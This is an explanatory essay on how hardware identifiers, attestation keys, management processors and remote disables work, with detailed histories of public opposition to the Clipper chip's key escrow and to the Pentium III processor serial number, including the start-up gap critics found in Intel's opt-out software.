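# Public backlash against hardware identifiers and embedded management features, from the Clipper chip to AI accelerators

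## Identifiers, management processors and remote disabling: how they work

A hardware identifier is a unique number or cryptographic key that a manufacturer sets in a chip or device during production. An embedded management feature is a function, usually run by a small processor with its own software, that lets someone inspect, configure or stop a machine without going through its operating system. Companies use identifiers to keep track of equipment they own, and management features to repair or restart machines remotely.

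Hardware identifiers and embedded management features have met public resistance on and off since 1993, when the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip whose keys the authorities could obtain. Some later features were dropped after protests, some stayed despite them, and others met little opposition. The subject has returned with proposals that AI accelerators, the chips that do the calculations for training and running AI models, should verify their location or enforce limits on their use.

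Four kinds of feature recur in this history. They differ in the power they give to outsiders, meaning anyone other than the machine's owner, such as a website, the manufacturer or a government.

| Feature | What an outsider can do with it | What the outsider depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A number that software can read | Recognise the same machine again | Honest software on that machine |
| A fused key that signs a challenge | Check that one particular genuine chip has replied | The manufacturer's certificates and the secrecy of the key |
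| A management processor | Inspect, configure or update the machine beneath its operating system | Administrator credentials, or the key that signs its software |
| A remote disable | Stop the machine from working | A channel to the machine, or the machine's need to renew a permission |

### A number that software can read

In the simplest design, the manufacturer writes a number into the chip and gives the processor an instruction that lets any program read it. The Pentium III had a 96-bit number of this kind, but Intel (1999) warned developers not to assume it was unique, because a chip running outside its specified conditions might report a wrong or duplicate number.

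Such errors matter less than the software between the number and the remote party requesting it. The cryptographer Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, compared the arrangement to a national identity card that shopkeepers may not look at, so they have to accept whatever number the customer gives. A website is in the shopkeeper's position because it receives the number from a program on a computer that somebody else controls. That person can patch the operating system to intercept the request and return an invented number.

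Copying the number is just as easy. Staff at any site that has read it once can present it elsewhere as their own. The number is therefore poor proof of identity, but it is still useful when the same party controls both the computer and the system reading it, as when a company inventories its own computers.

### A fused key that signs a challenge

A fused key is a secret that the manufacturer writes permanently into the chip and that the chip never outputs. It outputs only the results of calculations with the key. The usual way to use it is a challenge and a reply, which the US standards agency defines in NIST's *Challenge-Response Protocol*. In the version with a public key it runs like this:

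1. The manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone may know the public key. The matching private key stays in the fuses.
2. The verifier (the distant party who wants proof) picks a fresh random number, the challenge, and sends it.
3. The chip combines the challenge with its private key and sends back the result.
4. The verifier checks the result against the public key, and checks the certificate against a manufacturer's key that it already trusts.

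A small example shows why this resists copying. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes one of the simplest schemes, Schnorr's identification protocol, in which the chip sends a number before it receives the challenge. Powers and their products are taken modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 23 is kept. Suppose the chip's secret is 7, so its public key is 2⁷, which is 13. The chip picks a random number, say 5, and sends 2⁵, which is 9. The verifier sends the challenge 3. The chip replies with 5 − 3 × 7 = −16, which is equivalent to 6 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. The verifier computes 2⁶ × 13³, gets 9, and accepts. The two values match because 13³ is 2²¹, which cancels the −21 in the reply and leaves 2⁵.

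An eavesdropper who recorded this exchange might come back later and claim to be the chip. He sends 9, as before, but the verifier picks a new challenge, 8. If he replays the old reply, the verifier computes 2⁶ × 13⁸, gets 13 instead of the expected 9, and rejects him. Without the secret he can only try to guess the challenge in advance, and with a challenge of *k* bits his chance is 1 in 2ᵏ. Anyone could find the secret 7 in this example by trying eleven possibilities, but real systems use numbers far too large for that. Nvidia documents 384-bit elliptic-curve signatures for several of its components. A signature also saves a round trip, because the chip can answer in one message that covers the verifier's random number.

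Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it runs. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) traced how it works on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) used as an AI accelerator. The factory burns a unique Device Identity Key into each chip. When the chip starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, the maker's software that runs on the chip's own controllers, to derive a second key that signs reports. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia's root, replaces the root with its own stored copy in case the driver supplied a false one, and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It then fetches the signed report, which holds 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a component such as a piece of firmware, and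 compares these with reference values from another Nvidia service. If any record doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the chip is not in the expected state.

A fused key is difficult but not impossible to extract. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's design does not defend against an attacker who opens the package to probe its wiring, though the attempt will probably destroy the chip. A valid reply also proves only that a chip with the key took part, not where that chip is. A computer in one country can forward the challenge to a genuine chip in another and return its answer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation does not "speak to where the machine physically is".

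### Linkability

An identifier that stays the same lets separate organizations combine their records about its owner. Suppose a bookshop's website and a health forum both read the same processor number from one computer. The bookshop's file has the number 4C1A-07F3, the name Anna Berg, a street address and an order for two books on bankruptcy. The forum's file has the same number, the nickname "heron61" and eleven posts about depression, but not her real name. If the two companies exchanged files, or a data broker bought both, the matching number would link her name and address to the posts. Clearing her browser's stored data or choosing a new nickname would not prevent this, because the number comes from the chip.

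*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, 2013) calls this joining of records correlation, and gives the persistent use of one device ID or certificate as an example of what allows it. The opposite property is unlinkability, which means that an observer cannot tell, with useful probability, whether two items are related. Correlation can cause harm even when nobody knows the person's name. *Unsanctioned Tracking* (2015), from the web standards body W3C, gives the example of unrelated shops that share a customer's anonymous browser fingerprint. Advertisers can work out from her combined purchases that she is pregnant before she has told anyone.

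A fused key makes the problem worse in one respect. Anna Berg could avoid the match by faking a readable number, but she cannot fake a signature, which is also why signatures prevent fraud. If both sites require a signature from the same key, they can join her records and prove that the same key signed for both.

One partial solution is to put the same key into many devices. Powers, in *The Truth About Attestation*, explains that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for login devices, wants each attestation certificate to cover at least 100,000 units of a model, so that a site learns a device's model but nothing about the individual unit. But Camenisch points out that if every chip holds the same key, verifiers can no longer tell real chips from fakes once someone extracts the key from one chip and publishes it.

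A second way uses a trusted intermediary, which knows every chip's permanent key. The chip generates a separate key pair, and the intermediary certifies that it comes from a genuine chip, so the verifier never sees the permanent key. However, the intermediary has to be available for every transaction, and the chip is no longer anonymous if the intermediary shares its records with the verifier.

The third way is mathematical. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) describes a scheme for the Trusted Platform Module, a security component that stores keys and records which software a computer has started. The chip proves that it holds a certified secret *f* without revealing the secret or the certificate. It also sends the value ζᶠ, where ζ is a number that can differ from site to site. If the bookshop derives its ζ from its own name, it receives the same value each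 time Anna returns and can recognise her. The forum uses a different ζ, so it receives a value it cannot match to the bookshop's. If the chip picks a new ζ for every visit, the bookshop can no longer link Anna's visits, but it also cannot detect that one stolen key has been used a thousand times. Malicious software on Anna's own machine can defeat all these protections because, as Camenisch warns, it can simply add an identifier to every message.

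### Processors beneath the operating system

A management processor is a small separate processor that runs the maker's firmware independently of the operating system. Intel's Management Engine is the best-known example in personal computers. Servers have a baseboard management controller, which lets an administrator reach a machine even after its operating system has crashed. The H100 has several small controllers. Gu and colleagues describe one that checks signatures during start-up, one that handles initialisation and allocates the GPU's resources, and one that protects the keys.

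Management processors are powerful because they operate beneath the operating system. They can act without leaving a trace in it, so security software running on the operating system may not detect them, and reinstalling the operating system does not affect them. Anyone who can log in to the management processor or supply its firmware therefore has control over the machine that the owner's ordinary tools cannot detect or remove.

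Makers protect this firmware by signing it. Before a controller starts, the hardware checks the code's signature and runs only code validly signed by the maker. This stops intruders from planting altered firmware, but it also stops owners from correcting the code, stripping it down or replacing it. Firmware is closed when the maker also withholds the source code and ships only the machine-readable version. If signed firmware is open, an owner can read the source, build it and compare the result with what the chip runs. If it is closed, the owner can compare the chip's code only with the maker's own reference values. A matching hash shows that the chip runs the code the maker released, but not what that code does.

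Closed firmware can be studied, but few owners could do it. Gu and colleagues, eight specialists at IBM Research and Ohio State University, could not watch the controllers directly, so they intercepted traffic between Nvidia's driver and the chip and checked their guesses against patents and a conference talk. These sources disagreed about which controller performs attestation, and the team could not settle it. They also read the chip's whole 16-megabyte window of control registers in about 4.2 million four-byte reads. With the chip in its confidential mode, 99.78 per cent came back as zero, which could mean that nothing was there or that the chip was hiding it. Another 1,042 locations still returned values, and no public document explains all of them. The team did find weaknesses, among them unencrypted details of commands in transit, and reported them to Nvidia.

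### Remote disabling

A remote disable lets someone stop a device from a distance, and it comes in two designs. In the first, the device listens for a command and checks that it is genuine. This reverses the roles in the signed challenge, because the device now holds a public key and uses it to check the signature of whoever gives the order. An owner can block the command by disconnecting the device from the network. In the second design, the device needs a permission that expires unless someone renews it, so a disconnected device stops working when its permission runs out.

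The other three features make a remote disable more precise or easier to add. An identifier lets an outsider stop one machine and leave its neighbours running. Attestation can make access conditional on passing a check. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs release the keys for a confidential session only after the attestation chain has passed its checks. A maker who can update signed firmware can, in principle, add a remote disable to a machine that left the factory without one. This possibility is one reason people who agree on what a device does today can disagree about whether it has a backdoor, a hidden or reserved way in that the owner does not control.

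### Five questions to ask of every case

1. **Who controls the feature?** Look for whoever holds the signing key or can send the command, who may be someone other than the person who bought the machine. Several parties can share control, as when a law obliges a maker to use its power.
2. **Who benefits?** A phone that its owner can lock after a theft serves the owner. A number that lets a publisher refuse to run copied software serves the publisher. Many features do some of both, and the shares are usually what people argue about.
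3. **What is the default?** An opt-in feature is off until the owner turns it on, an opt-out feature on until the owner turns it off. Most people never change the setting, so the default largely decides how many machines use the feature.
4. **Can the owner turn it off, and at what price?** W3C describes web cookies as effectively opt-out, since users can block them but may find that sites stop working properly. "Off" also has degrees. Software could switch off the Pentium III's number only until the processor next reset, and a fused key stays in the chip whatever the settings.
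5. **Can anyone inspect it?** An owner rarely will. W3C makes the point that many users do not understand the details of how cookies work either, yet because the mechanism is visible, researchers, campaigners and regulators can examine it for them. For closed firmware that substitute is largely missing, and the owner has to rely on the maker's account.

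## The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In 1992 AT&T announced the Telephone Security Device 3600, a box the size of a paperback that scrambled telephone calls. It plugged in between the handset and the base of an ordinary telephone. If both people on a call had one, eavesdroppers, including the police, could not understand the conversation. The device used DES, an encryption standard that the US government had adopted in the 1970s.

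The FBI briefed the White House on 26 January 1993, six days after Bill Clinton became president. Two weeks later the bureau's director, Sessions (1993), sent a written proposal. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, had designed a chip called Clipper that AT&T could use in place of DES. It encrypted more strongly than DES but still let the police listen through key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of encryption keys so that the authorities can obtain them. The government would buy 9,000 of the modified devices at about $1,000 each, probably with money from a fund of forfeited assets. The White House announced the plan on 16 April in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), which called it a "voluntary program" to make telephone calls more private "while meeting the legitimate needs of law enforcement".

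### How the police would listen

According to Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), every Clipper chip left the factory with a 32-bit unit identifier (in effect a serial number), an 80-bit unit key unique to that chip, and a family key shared by all Clipper chips. The unit key resembled the fused keys used for attestation, except that the government kept a copy.

To make that copy harder to misuse, the plan was to split it between two agencies, neither of which could work out the key alone. Suppose the key is 1011. One agency holds a random number, 0110, and the other holds 1101. Writing 1 wherever the two numbers differ and 0 wherever they agree gives back 1011. The agency with 0110 knows nothing about the key, because each of the sixteen possible keys would fit some value of the other share. Attorney General Janet Reno chose the standards agency NIST and the Treasury to hold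 the shares, according to the chronology kept by EPIC, a privacy group that fought the chip. A call and a wiretap would then go like this:

1. The two devices agree on a fresh 80-bit session key for the call, by a method that never sends the key itself down the line.
2. Each chip encrypts the session key with its own unit key, adds its identifier and a checksum, and encrypts the whole with the family key. The result is the Law Enforcement Access Field.
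3. The device sends this field ahead of the conversation. The chip at the other end decrypts nothing until it has received a field that passes its check.
4. Police with a court order record the call and the field, open the field with the family key and read the identifier.
5. They send the identifier to the two agencies, and each returns its share. The combined shares give the unit key, which unlocks the session key, which unlocks the conversation.

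Because the unit key never changed, releasing both shares once made it possible to decrypt any recorded call that the chip had ever encrypted. Only procedural rules limited the police to the dates in the court order. Each call also carried the chip's identifier, which anyone with the family key could read without asking either agency.

The NSA classified Skipjack, the cipher inside the Clipper chip, so the public could inspect very little of the system. NIST asked a few outside experts to review the cipher in private, and they reported in its favour in July 1993.

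### The defenders' case

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University and one of those reviewers, was the best-known defender outside government. In *D.Denning Reply*, Denning (1994) began with how much the police relied on wiretaps. She cited an FBI official's estimate that the bureau used them in over 90 per cent of terrorism cases, and a Chicago case in which it had thwarted a street gang acting for the Libyan government. The estimate came from an interested party, but few people were tapped. *Big Brother Calling* (Garfinkel, 1995), a *Wired* review of the AT&T device, put the previous year's court-approved telephone taps at 1,154, 76 per cent of them in drug investigations.

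Defenders also pointed out that escrow gave the police no new legal power. They would need the same court order as before, and would then have to satisfy two more agencies. Anybody who could reach an ordinary telephone line could tap it, but a corrupt officer who tapped a Clipper telephone would hear only noise. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel, wrote in *Wired* in 1994 that escrow would make illegal wiretapping by a rogue officer "as a practical matter, impossible". On this view, honest citizens gained protection from criminals, corporate spies and foreign governments and gave up nothing, since the police could already listen with a warrant. Garfinkel, a critic of the policy, agreed that the device might suit anyone who was not worried about "Uncle Sam".

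Baker and Denning both gave reasons why criminals might buy telephones that the police could open. Baker said that criminals who avoided them would have to build their own systems, which would not work with the equipment that most other people used. Denning thought that some criminals might end up with escrow anyway. The government would be ordering escrowed products, and vendors might favour them because they were easier to export, so they could be the most convenient choice for a criminal who wanted to talk to the rest of the world. Both predictions are in the archive at Elon University.

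Much of the disagreement arose because people compared the chip with different alternatives. Clipper offered more privacy than an unencrypted telephone but less than the DES device that AT&T had already built and recalled when it switched to Clipper.

The fear that encryption would soon keep the police from getting evidence was premature at the least. Blaze found that investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. His explanation was that they turned to the computers at either end, where the unencrypted text can usually be found. Baker still maintained in a 2021 interview that the NSA had been right, saying that criminals and terrorists were now misusing really strong encryption.

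### Objections, petitions and a poll

When NIST invited comments on the proposed standard, it received 320 letters. Nearly all were hostile, including several from government agencies. Elmer-DeWitt's *Time* article *Who Should Keep the Keys?* (1994) listed the main complaints: criminals would use something else, officials could abuse the store of keys, and a hacker might steal it. Whitfield Diffie, co-inventor of public-key cryptography, argued in a *Wired* interview excerpted at Elon University that modern cryptography had freed people from keeping secret keys for longer than they needed them, and that escrow brought this weakness back. AT&T's original device could delete a call's key when the callers hung up, leaving nothing to steal. Diffie also saw no way to trust secret mechanisms from an organisation that spent most of its budget on spying.

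The administration nevertheless adopted the chip as a voluntary standard on 4 February 1994. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, ran an electronic petition against it. The petition had 45,000 signatures by March and, by EPIC's count, eventually more than 50,000.

That month *Time* and CNN published a poll of 1,000 Americans by the firm Yankelovich Partners. Two-thirds said that protecting the privacy of telephone calls was more important than preserving the ability of the police to conduct wiretaps. Elmer-DeWitt reported that 80 per cent opposed the chip "when informed about the Clipper Chip". He paraphrased both questions and did not report what the interviewers had told people about the chip, which could easily have changed the result by more than the sampling error of two or three points. The 80 per cent is also less remarkable when compared with results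 from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. According to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward wiretapping* (1996), 76 per cent disapproved of wiretapping in 1994, and the share had stayed between 69 and 80 per cent since 1974. The poll may therefore have measured a long-standing dislike of wiretaps more than opposition to the chip itself. Wiretapping stayed legal throughout that period, which is a reason to doubt that such majorities have much effect on policy.

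In *80% of even the *NON*net public oppose Clipper (...when informed)*, McCandlish (1994), an activist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, urged Clipper's opponents to put the 80% figure on flyers and T-shirts. McCandlish argued that once everyone knew about Clipper, "even Clinton" would not dare to defy them.

Companies worried instead that foreign customers would not buy equipment to which the US government held the keys. Apple's lobbyist told Elmer-DeWitt that "Industry is unanimous on this", although AT&T (1993) had announced that it was the first company to commit to the chip. About two dozen companies and trade groups openly opposed the chip, and no firm other than AT&T ever brought out a full product based on it.

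A panel of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals, tried to find common ground. Its members included Denning, Diffie and an NSA official. In *Codes, Keys and Conflicts*, Landau, Kent and colleagues (1994) reported agreement that strong cryptography was necessary. They attributed the remaining dispute partly to differing estimates of cost and even more to differing values, especially how to rank protection from criminals against protection from the government.

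### Blaze's finding

Sessions had told the White House that the escrow procedures must be flawless and must also create "a strong perception that it is faultless". That perception lasted about a year. Matt Blaze was a young researcher at Bell Laboratories, part of AT&T, which was selling the Clipper device. The NSA gave him samples of a newer product, a computer card with the same escrow functions, and agreed to let him publish his findings. He wanted to know what prevented someone from using the strong cipher while denying the police a usable access field.

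Blaze found that the receiving chip's check on the law enforcement access field was too weak. A user with ordinary access to a chip could produce a field that passed the check but from which the police could recover nothing. Blaze sent his paper to the NSA in April 1994, and by his account the agency took it in good humour. Someone then passed a copy to *The New York Times*, which put the story at the top of its front page.

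The flaw weakened Baker's argument that criminals who avoided escrow would be unable to communicate with everyone else's equipment, because a doctored device could talk to ordinary Clipper telephones while the NSA's own cipher protected the call from the police. The flaw exposed nobody's calls, so it did not confirm the fear of stolen keys. It also suggested that secret review by a few experts was a poor substitute for testing by outsiders, although the reviewers' favourable report had concerned the cipher, in which Blaze found no fault.

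### Few buyers, and a second attempt

AT&T had sold about 17,000 of the devices, in all versions, by the autumn of 1995. The FBI had bought 9,000 Clipper models, hoping to start a market. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a set of annotated photographs, records that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years. The device cost $1,295 and was useless unless the other party had one too, so it would have been hard to sell with any chip inside. The sales figures therefore do not show that private buyers rejected escrow itself. Blaze thought the cost alone would have made Clipper fail, because it required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free.

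*A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study by Jarvis and Martin from Royal Holloway, University of London, traces how the policy outlasted the chip. In July 1996 the White House relaunched the idea as "key recovery", with trusted private firms holding the keys instead of federal agencies. It used export controls to persuade companies to take part. Companies could normally export encryption with keys of up to 40 bits, and in October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered them 56 bits for two years if they committed to building key recovery into future products. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on it, and more than forty others joined later. It is unclear how sincere they were. Jim Bidzos, head of the encryption company RSADSI and a member of the alliance, wrote in September 1997 that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's personal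 and professional lives. By the end of that year the administration had largely given up on the plan.

### Why escrow failed

To find out why, Jarvis and Martin used court records, press reports and private archives. They also asked 55 people connected with the policy for interviews, and in early 2021 spoke to the 11 who agreed, including Baker, Denning and Bidzos. Jarvis and Martin conclude that the deciding factor was industry's warning that escrow would cost it foreign sales.

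They give the other explanations less weight. Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and anyone could use it to avoid escrow. But it was so hard to use that Denning thought it had "no impact at all" on the policy, and Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called it background noise. Its indirect effect was probably larger, since it helped companies argue that export controls were pointless. A trade association had already counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, against 133 American ones.

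Pressure from Congress is also a weak explanation for the White House's withdrawal. Members introduced bills to promote escrow and bills to forbid it, but none passed. Pednekar-Magal and Shields had argued in 2003 that the White House withdrew because Congress would otherwise have forced it to, but Jarvis and Martin's interviewees thought this mattered little.

None of the eleven named Blaze's flaw as decisive, and the administration was still pursuing the policy three years after he found it. That reasoning works for the policy but less well for the chip, which had few private customers and could easily be hurt by a front-page story about a defect. The same reasoning would also count against the companies' opposition, a conclusion Jarvis and Martin do not want. The companies had been complaining since 1993, and the administration adopted Clipper over their objections, so their opposition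 had failed to stop escrow for even longer than the flaw had.

The position of foreign governments changed in 1997. The US had lobbied the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, to endorse escrow, but the guidelines it issued that year did not. In October the European Commission rejected the idea, warning that people who feared monitoring might stay offline. Officials could previously dismiss the companies' prediction about foreign customers as self-interested, but now two of the bodies best placed to speak for those markets had come close to confirming it. Industry had pressed the government for four years, and the refusals abroad best explain why that pressure succeeded when it did.

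One interviewee, Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, argued strongly that public protest helped defeat the policy. He said that court rulings against the export rules had brought it "to its knees", and that the administration could not carry on with so much of the country against it. Jarvis and Martin doubt that he was well placed to see industry's lobbying. McConnell, who was closer to the decision, recalled that the court cases never came up in the policy papers. But the sample leans towards people who worked in or around Washington, who would notice a lobbyist's visit more readily than a slow change in what voters would accept. They were also recalling events from about 25 years earlier, and the sample includes nobody from Microsoft, which led the lobbying, or from AT&T.

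Baker doubted that the privacy groups could have won alone, but thought that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins". The companies helped fund the campaigners, who made sure that foreign buyers had heard of the backdoor. He also thought that the commercial argument was not challenged enough. The US might have let other countries hold the keys to products sold there, under the authority of their own courts, but he recalled that no one wanted to work out such an arrangement and that nobody would have believed the NSA about what customers would buy.

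## The Pentium III serial number, 1999 to 2000, and its successors

Privacy campaigners had the computer industry on their side against the Clipper chip, but in January 1999 they took on the industry's biggest chip maker. Intel, which made about 85 per cent of the world's computer processors according to the South China Morning Post's *Intel retreats on IDs for chips*, had decided to give every new Pentium III a processor serial number (PSN). This feature came from a company rather than the government, and Intel hoped that shops, banks and software publishers would find it useful.

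### Reading the number and switching it off

Intel's processors already had an instruction, CPUID, that any program could run to find out what kind of chip it was running on. Intel explained in a March 1999 application note how the Pentium III extended this instruction to identify the individual chip. A program puts a request code into one of the processor's registers (its small internal storage slots) and runs CPUID, and the chip returns its answer in the registers. Request 1 returns 32 bits that give the family, model and revision. Request 3, added with the serial number, returns another 64 bits. Together, the two answers form the 96-bit number, which Intel asked developers to display as six groups of four hexadecimal digits.

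On the first Pentium IIIs, the serial number began with 0000-067, followed by one digit for the revision. Every chip of the same revision shared those eight digits, so only the last sixteen could distinguish one machine from another.

Software could switch the number off by writing a 1 to a particular bit in a control register. The bit stayed set until the processor reset, usually when the computer restarted, so a program could not quietly turn the number back on before then. To keep the number off, software had to set the bit again after every restart. A program could also tell that the number had been switched off, because CPUID still identified the chip as a Pentium III but no longer responded to request 3. A website that used the number could therefore recognise visitors who were withholding it and turn them away.

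A website had to send a program to a visitor's computer to read the serial number, although some early coverage gave the impression that the number traveled across the internet by itself. The ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), drawing on *The Washington Post*, said that a connected machine would "automatically pump out" its number. A PC maker's guide for buyers, *Why would I want to turn off my processor serial number?*, pointed out that almost all browsers warned users before downloading such a program. The protection this gave depended on whether users read the warnings.

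### The first week

Reports differ on whether Intel announced the number on 20 or 21 January 1999. MC Press Online's *We Know What You Did Last Session* reported that Patrick Gelsinger, an Intel vice president, said more than 30 companies had already committed to using it. He expected it to identify people who visited websites or wanted to enter protected chat rooms. The number would be on by default. Owners could turn it off with software, but it would come back on at every restart.

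On Friday 22 January Edward Markey, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for consumer protection, urged Intel to reconsider. He objected that websites could read the serial numbers and use them to track people across the internet (Wallack 1999, *Intel moves to counter critics*, *Boston Herald*). He compared this to a shopping mall where shopkeepers tell one another what each customer buys.

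The following Monday, 25 January, three groups announced a boycott of the Pentium III: EPIC, which had also campaigned against Clipper, Privacy International, and Junkbusters, a small New Jersey company that lobbied on technology. They published a parody of the "Intel Inside" logo that read "Big Brother Inside". Within hours Intel agreed to have the number off by default. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*, the company would supply computer makers with software that turned the number off unless the user chose otherwise, and offer it to people who already had the chip. The word "permanently" was too strong, because Intel did not change the chip.

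Markey called the new default "a great victory for consumers". In CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999), Jason Catlett, the president of Junkbusters, agreed that it was better but kept the boycott going until he had seen the technical details. David Banisar, a lawyer at EPIC, thought it did not address the main danger, since a website could still require people to reveal the number to enter.

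The ACLU and three other groups made much the same argument on 28 January in a letter to Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett. They feared that the number could turn a largely anonymous web into one where people had to identify themselves to take part, "whether the default is on or off". They supported Intel's aim of safer online trade but asked the company to find a way to achieve it without a unique number.

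Steve May, a Republican in the Arizona House of Representatives, went further than any of them, announcing on 27 January that he was preparing a bill to ban the manufacture and sale of processor serial numbers. Intel, which had a large factory in Chandler, Arizona, asked to meet him, according to GayToday's *Intel Chip Ban to be Introduced in Arizona*. May did not think the change of default was enough, because Microsoft and other Intel partners planned to build the number into their own products.

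### A gap during start-up

Intel could choose the default in its own software, but computer makers decided how the machines were set when they shipped. At a preview of the chip on 17 February, Intel said many consumer PC makers were shipping the control software with the number off, and treated the matter as a non-issue for corporate buyers. In CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999), Catlett called the concession "a piece of sleight of hand", arguing that Intel had never controlled the default. Howard High, an Intel spokesman, replied that buyers who did not find the software on their hard drives would get it on a CD.

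The British cryptographer Brian Gladman then showed that the software would not fully protect even the owners who had it. Gladman (1999), in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, examined Intel's recommendations for the campaign group Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK), after a meeting with the company and with help from its engineers. Intel had recommended two controls with opposite defaults. Its Windows program would turn the number off, but the optional switch in the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a PC, would leave it on. If a manufacturer followed both recommendations, the machine started like this:

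1. The owner turns on the PC. This resets the processor, so software can read the number.
2. The BIOS runs with its default setting and leaves the number readable.
3. Windows starts and runs any component that an installed program has asked it to run at start-up. Any of these can read the number.
4. Intel's control program runs and switches the number off until the next reset.

A program therefore needed only one restart after installation to get the number, and restarts were normal when people installed software. Intel's program turned the number off a moment later, but by then the other program had a copy. The owner would still see an icon on the screen indicating that the feature was off.

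A BIOS switch set to "off" would have closed most of this gap, because the number would have been unavailable before Windows started. Gladman doubted that most owners would use one, because some manufacturers might not provide it and many owners lacked the skill or confidence to change the setting. He asked manufacturers to include the switch and deliver PCs with the number turned off. He also thought that reading the number against the owner's wishes would almost certainly be a crime under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, but that the law would deter mainly the companies least likely to try it. Hackers would ignore it, and police and intelligence agencies were often exempt.

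Intel's program also left a gap when a computer woke from sleep. The German magazine *c't* reported on 22 February that software could turn the number back on without a restart. Intel disputed that *c't* had done this, but conceded in a briefing for PC makers dated 3 March that some PCs reset the processor when they woke, which made the number readable again. Intel's program checked the setting about every 15 seconds and turned the number off if necessary, so a program that ran soon after the machine woke could read the number before it was turned off again. The Register, a British technology news site, later published the briefing as *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs*.

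These gaps gave computer makers a reason to act on their own. IBM announced that it would disable the number in the BIOS of its Pentium III PCs, and Dell also shipped machines with it off, according to The Independent's *Network*. IBM accepted that the privacy concerns were legitimate and argued that consumers would adopt the internet only as far as they trusted the technology. Companies had made a similar argument against Clipper when they warned of lost foreign sales.

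The Center for Democracy and Technology and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse also complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. They accused Intel of unfair and deceptive practices and asked the commission to stop shipments of the chip. According to the news site Tech Monitor, they called Intel deceptive mainly because it had presented the number as a security feature without mentioning privacy. In April other groups added to the complaint, including the Gay and Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation, which feared that hate groups might use the data to target its members. A spokeswoman said in Computerworld New Zealand's *Pentium III serial number protest gains* that the FTC disclosed its response to a complaint only if it took action.

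### Intel's case and the critics' replies

Intel's most convincing argument was that a number in the processor could help support departments at companies with many PCs identify faulty machines, keep an inventory or set up computers remotely. Gladman accepted this benefit, and Schneier's criticism that software could fake the number hardly applied to these uses.

The argument about online trade was weaker. Intel proposed the number as a check in addition to passwords, so that a thief who had stolen a customer's password could not use it from another computer. Gladman agreed that customers might gain some protection by asking a bank or shop to accept transactions only from their own PC, but he expected little improvement until PCs became more secure. Schneier said the number could not help a designer verify identity, prevent copying or secure online trade at all. He predicted that patches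 to randomise the number would appear within days.

Schneier argued that the serial number would threaten privacy even though people could fake it, because those who faked it would be people with something to hide, while everyone else would lose their privacy without knowing it. He had made the same complaint about Clipper, but it applied better to the serial number. Faking the number took only altered software on one's own machine, and a shop tracking its ordinary customers would not much care if a few of them faked theirs.

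Critics also disagreed with Intel about how new the risk was. Websites already tracked visitors with cookies, small files stored in the visitor's browser. Barry Steinhardt of the ACLU pointed out that a cookie from one site was meaningless to another. He compared the processor's number to the Social Security number, which many unrelated American organisations use to identify the same person. Gladman was particularly worried about people who wrote under pseudonyms in countries where political speech was dangerous.

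Publishers could also use the number to make software run only on the PC it was bought for. Gladman thought this might reduce copying and so lower prices, but he expected it to cause trouble for honest customers, who could replace an old PC and find that their programs no longer worked until they registered each one again.

Gladman and Schneier both supported one other use of the number, tracing stolen chips. Processors were so valuable that thieves hijacked the trucks carrying them, and Schneier thought a list of stolen numbers would destroy the market for stolen chips. Intel had said it would not use the number this way. It had also promised not to keep a record of customers' numbers, so its efforts to calm the privacy dispute were hard to reconcile with the use its critics liked best.

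Intel told PC makers that few people had complained. It reported a hundred or more queries a day, against thousands a day in 1994, when customers discovered that the original Pentium made errors in some calculations. Ten times as many people were now online, so if the figures are right, complaints per internet user were about a hundredth of the 1994 level, or less. But the comparison favors Intel, because the 1994 customers owned a faulty chip and had a practical reason to contact the company, which eventually spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a recall. Hardly anyone owned a Pentium III yet when people complained about the serial number. The figures also came from Intel's publicity staff, who wanted to reassure the companies selling its chips.

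Sales are better evidence that the boycott had little direct effect. Intel launched the chip on 26 February and planned to spend more than $300 million on advertising it. In March, an Intel official said sales were slightly ahead of the company's forecasts, according to the Buffalo News (1999). The newspaper attributed this to most PC buyers being businesses, which worried less about privacy and more about network security. The official had an interest in reporting good sales, but a serious loss of customers would have been hard to hide.

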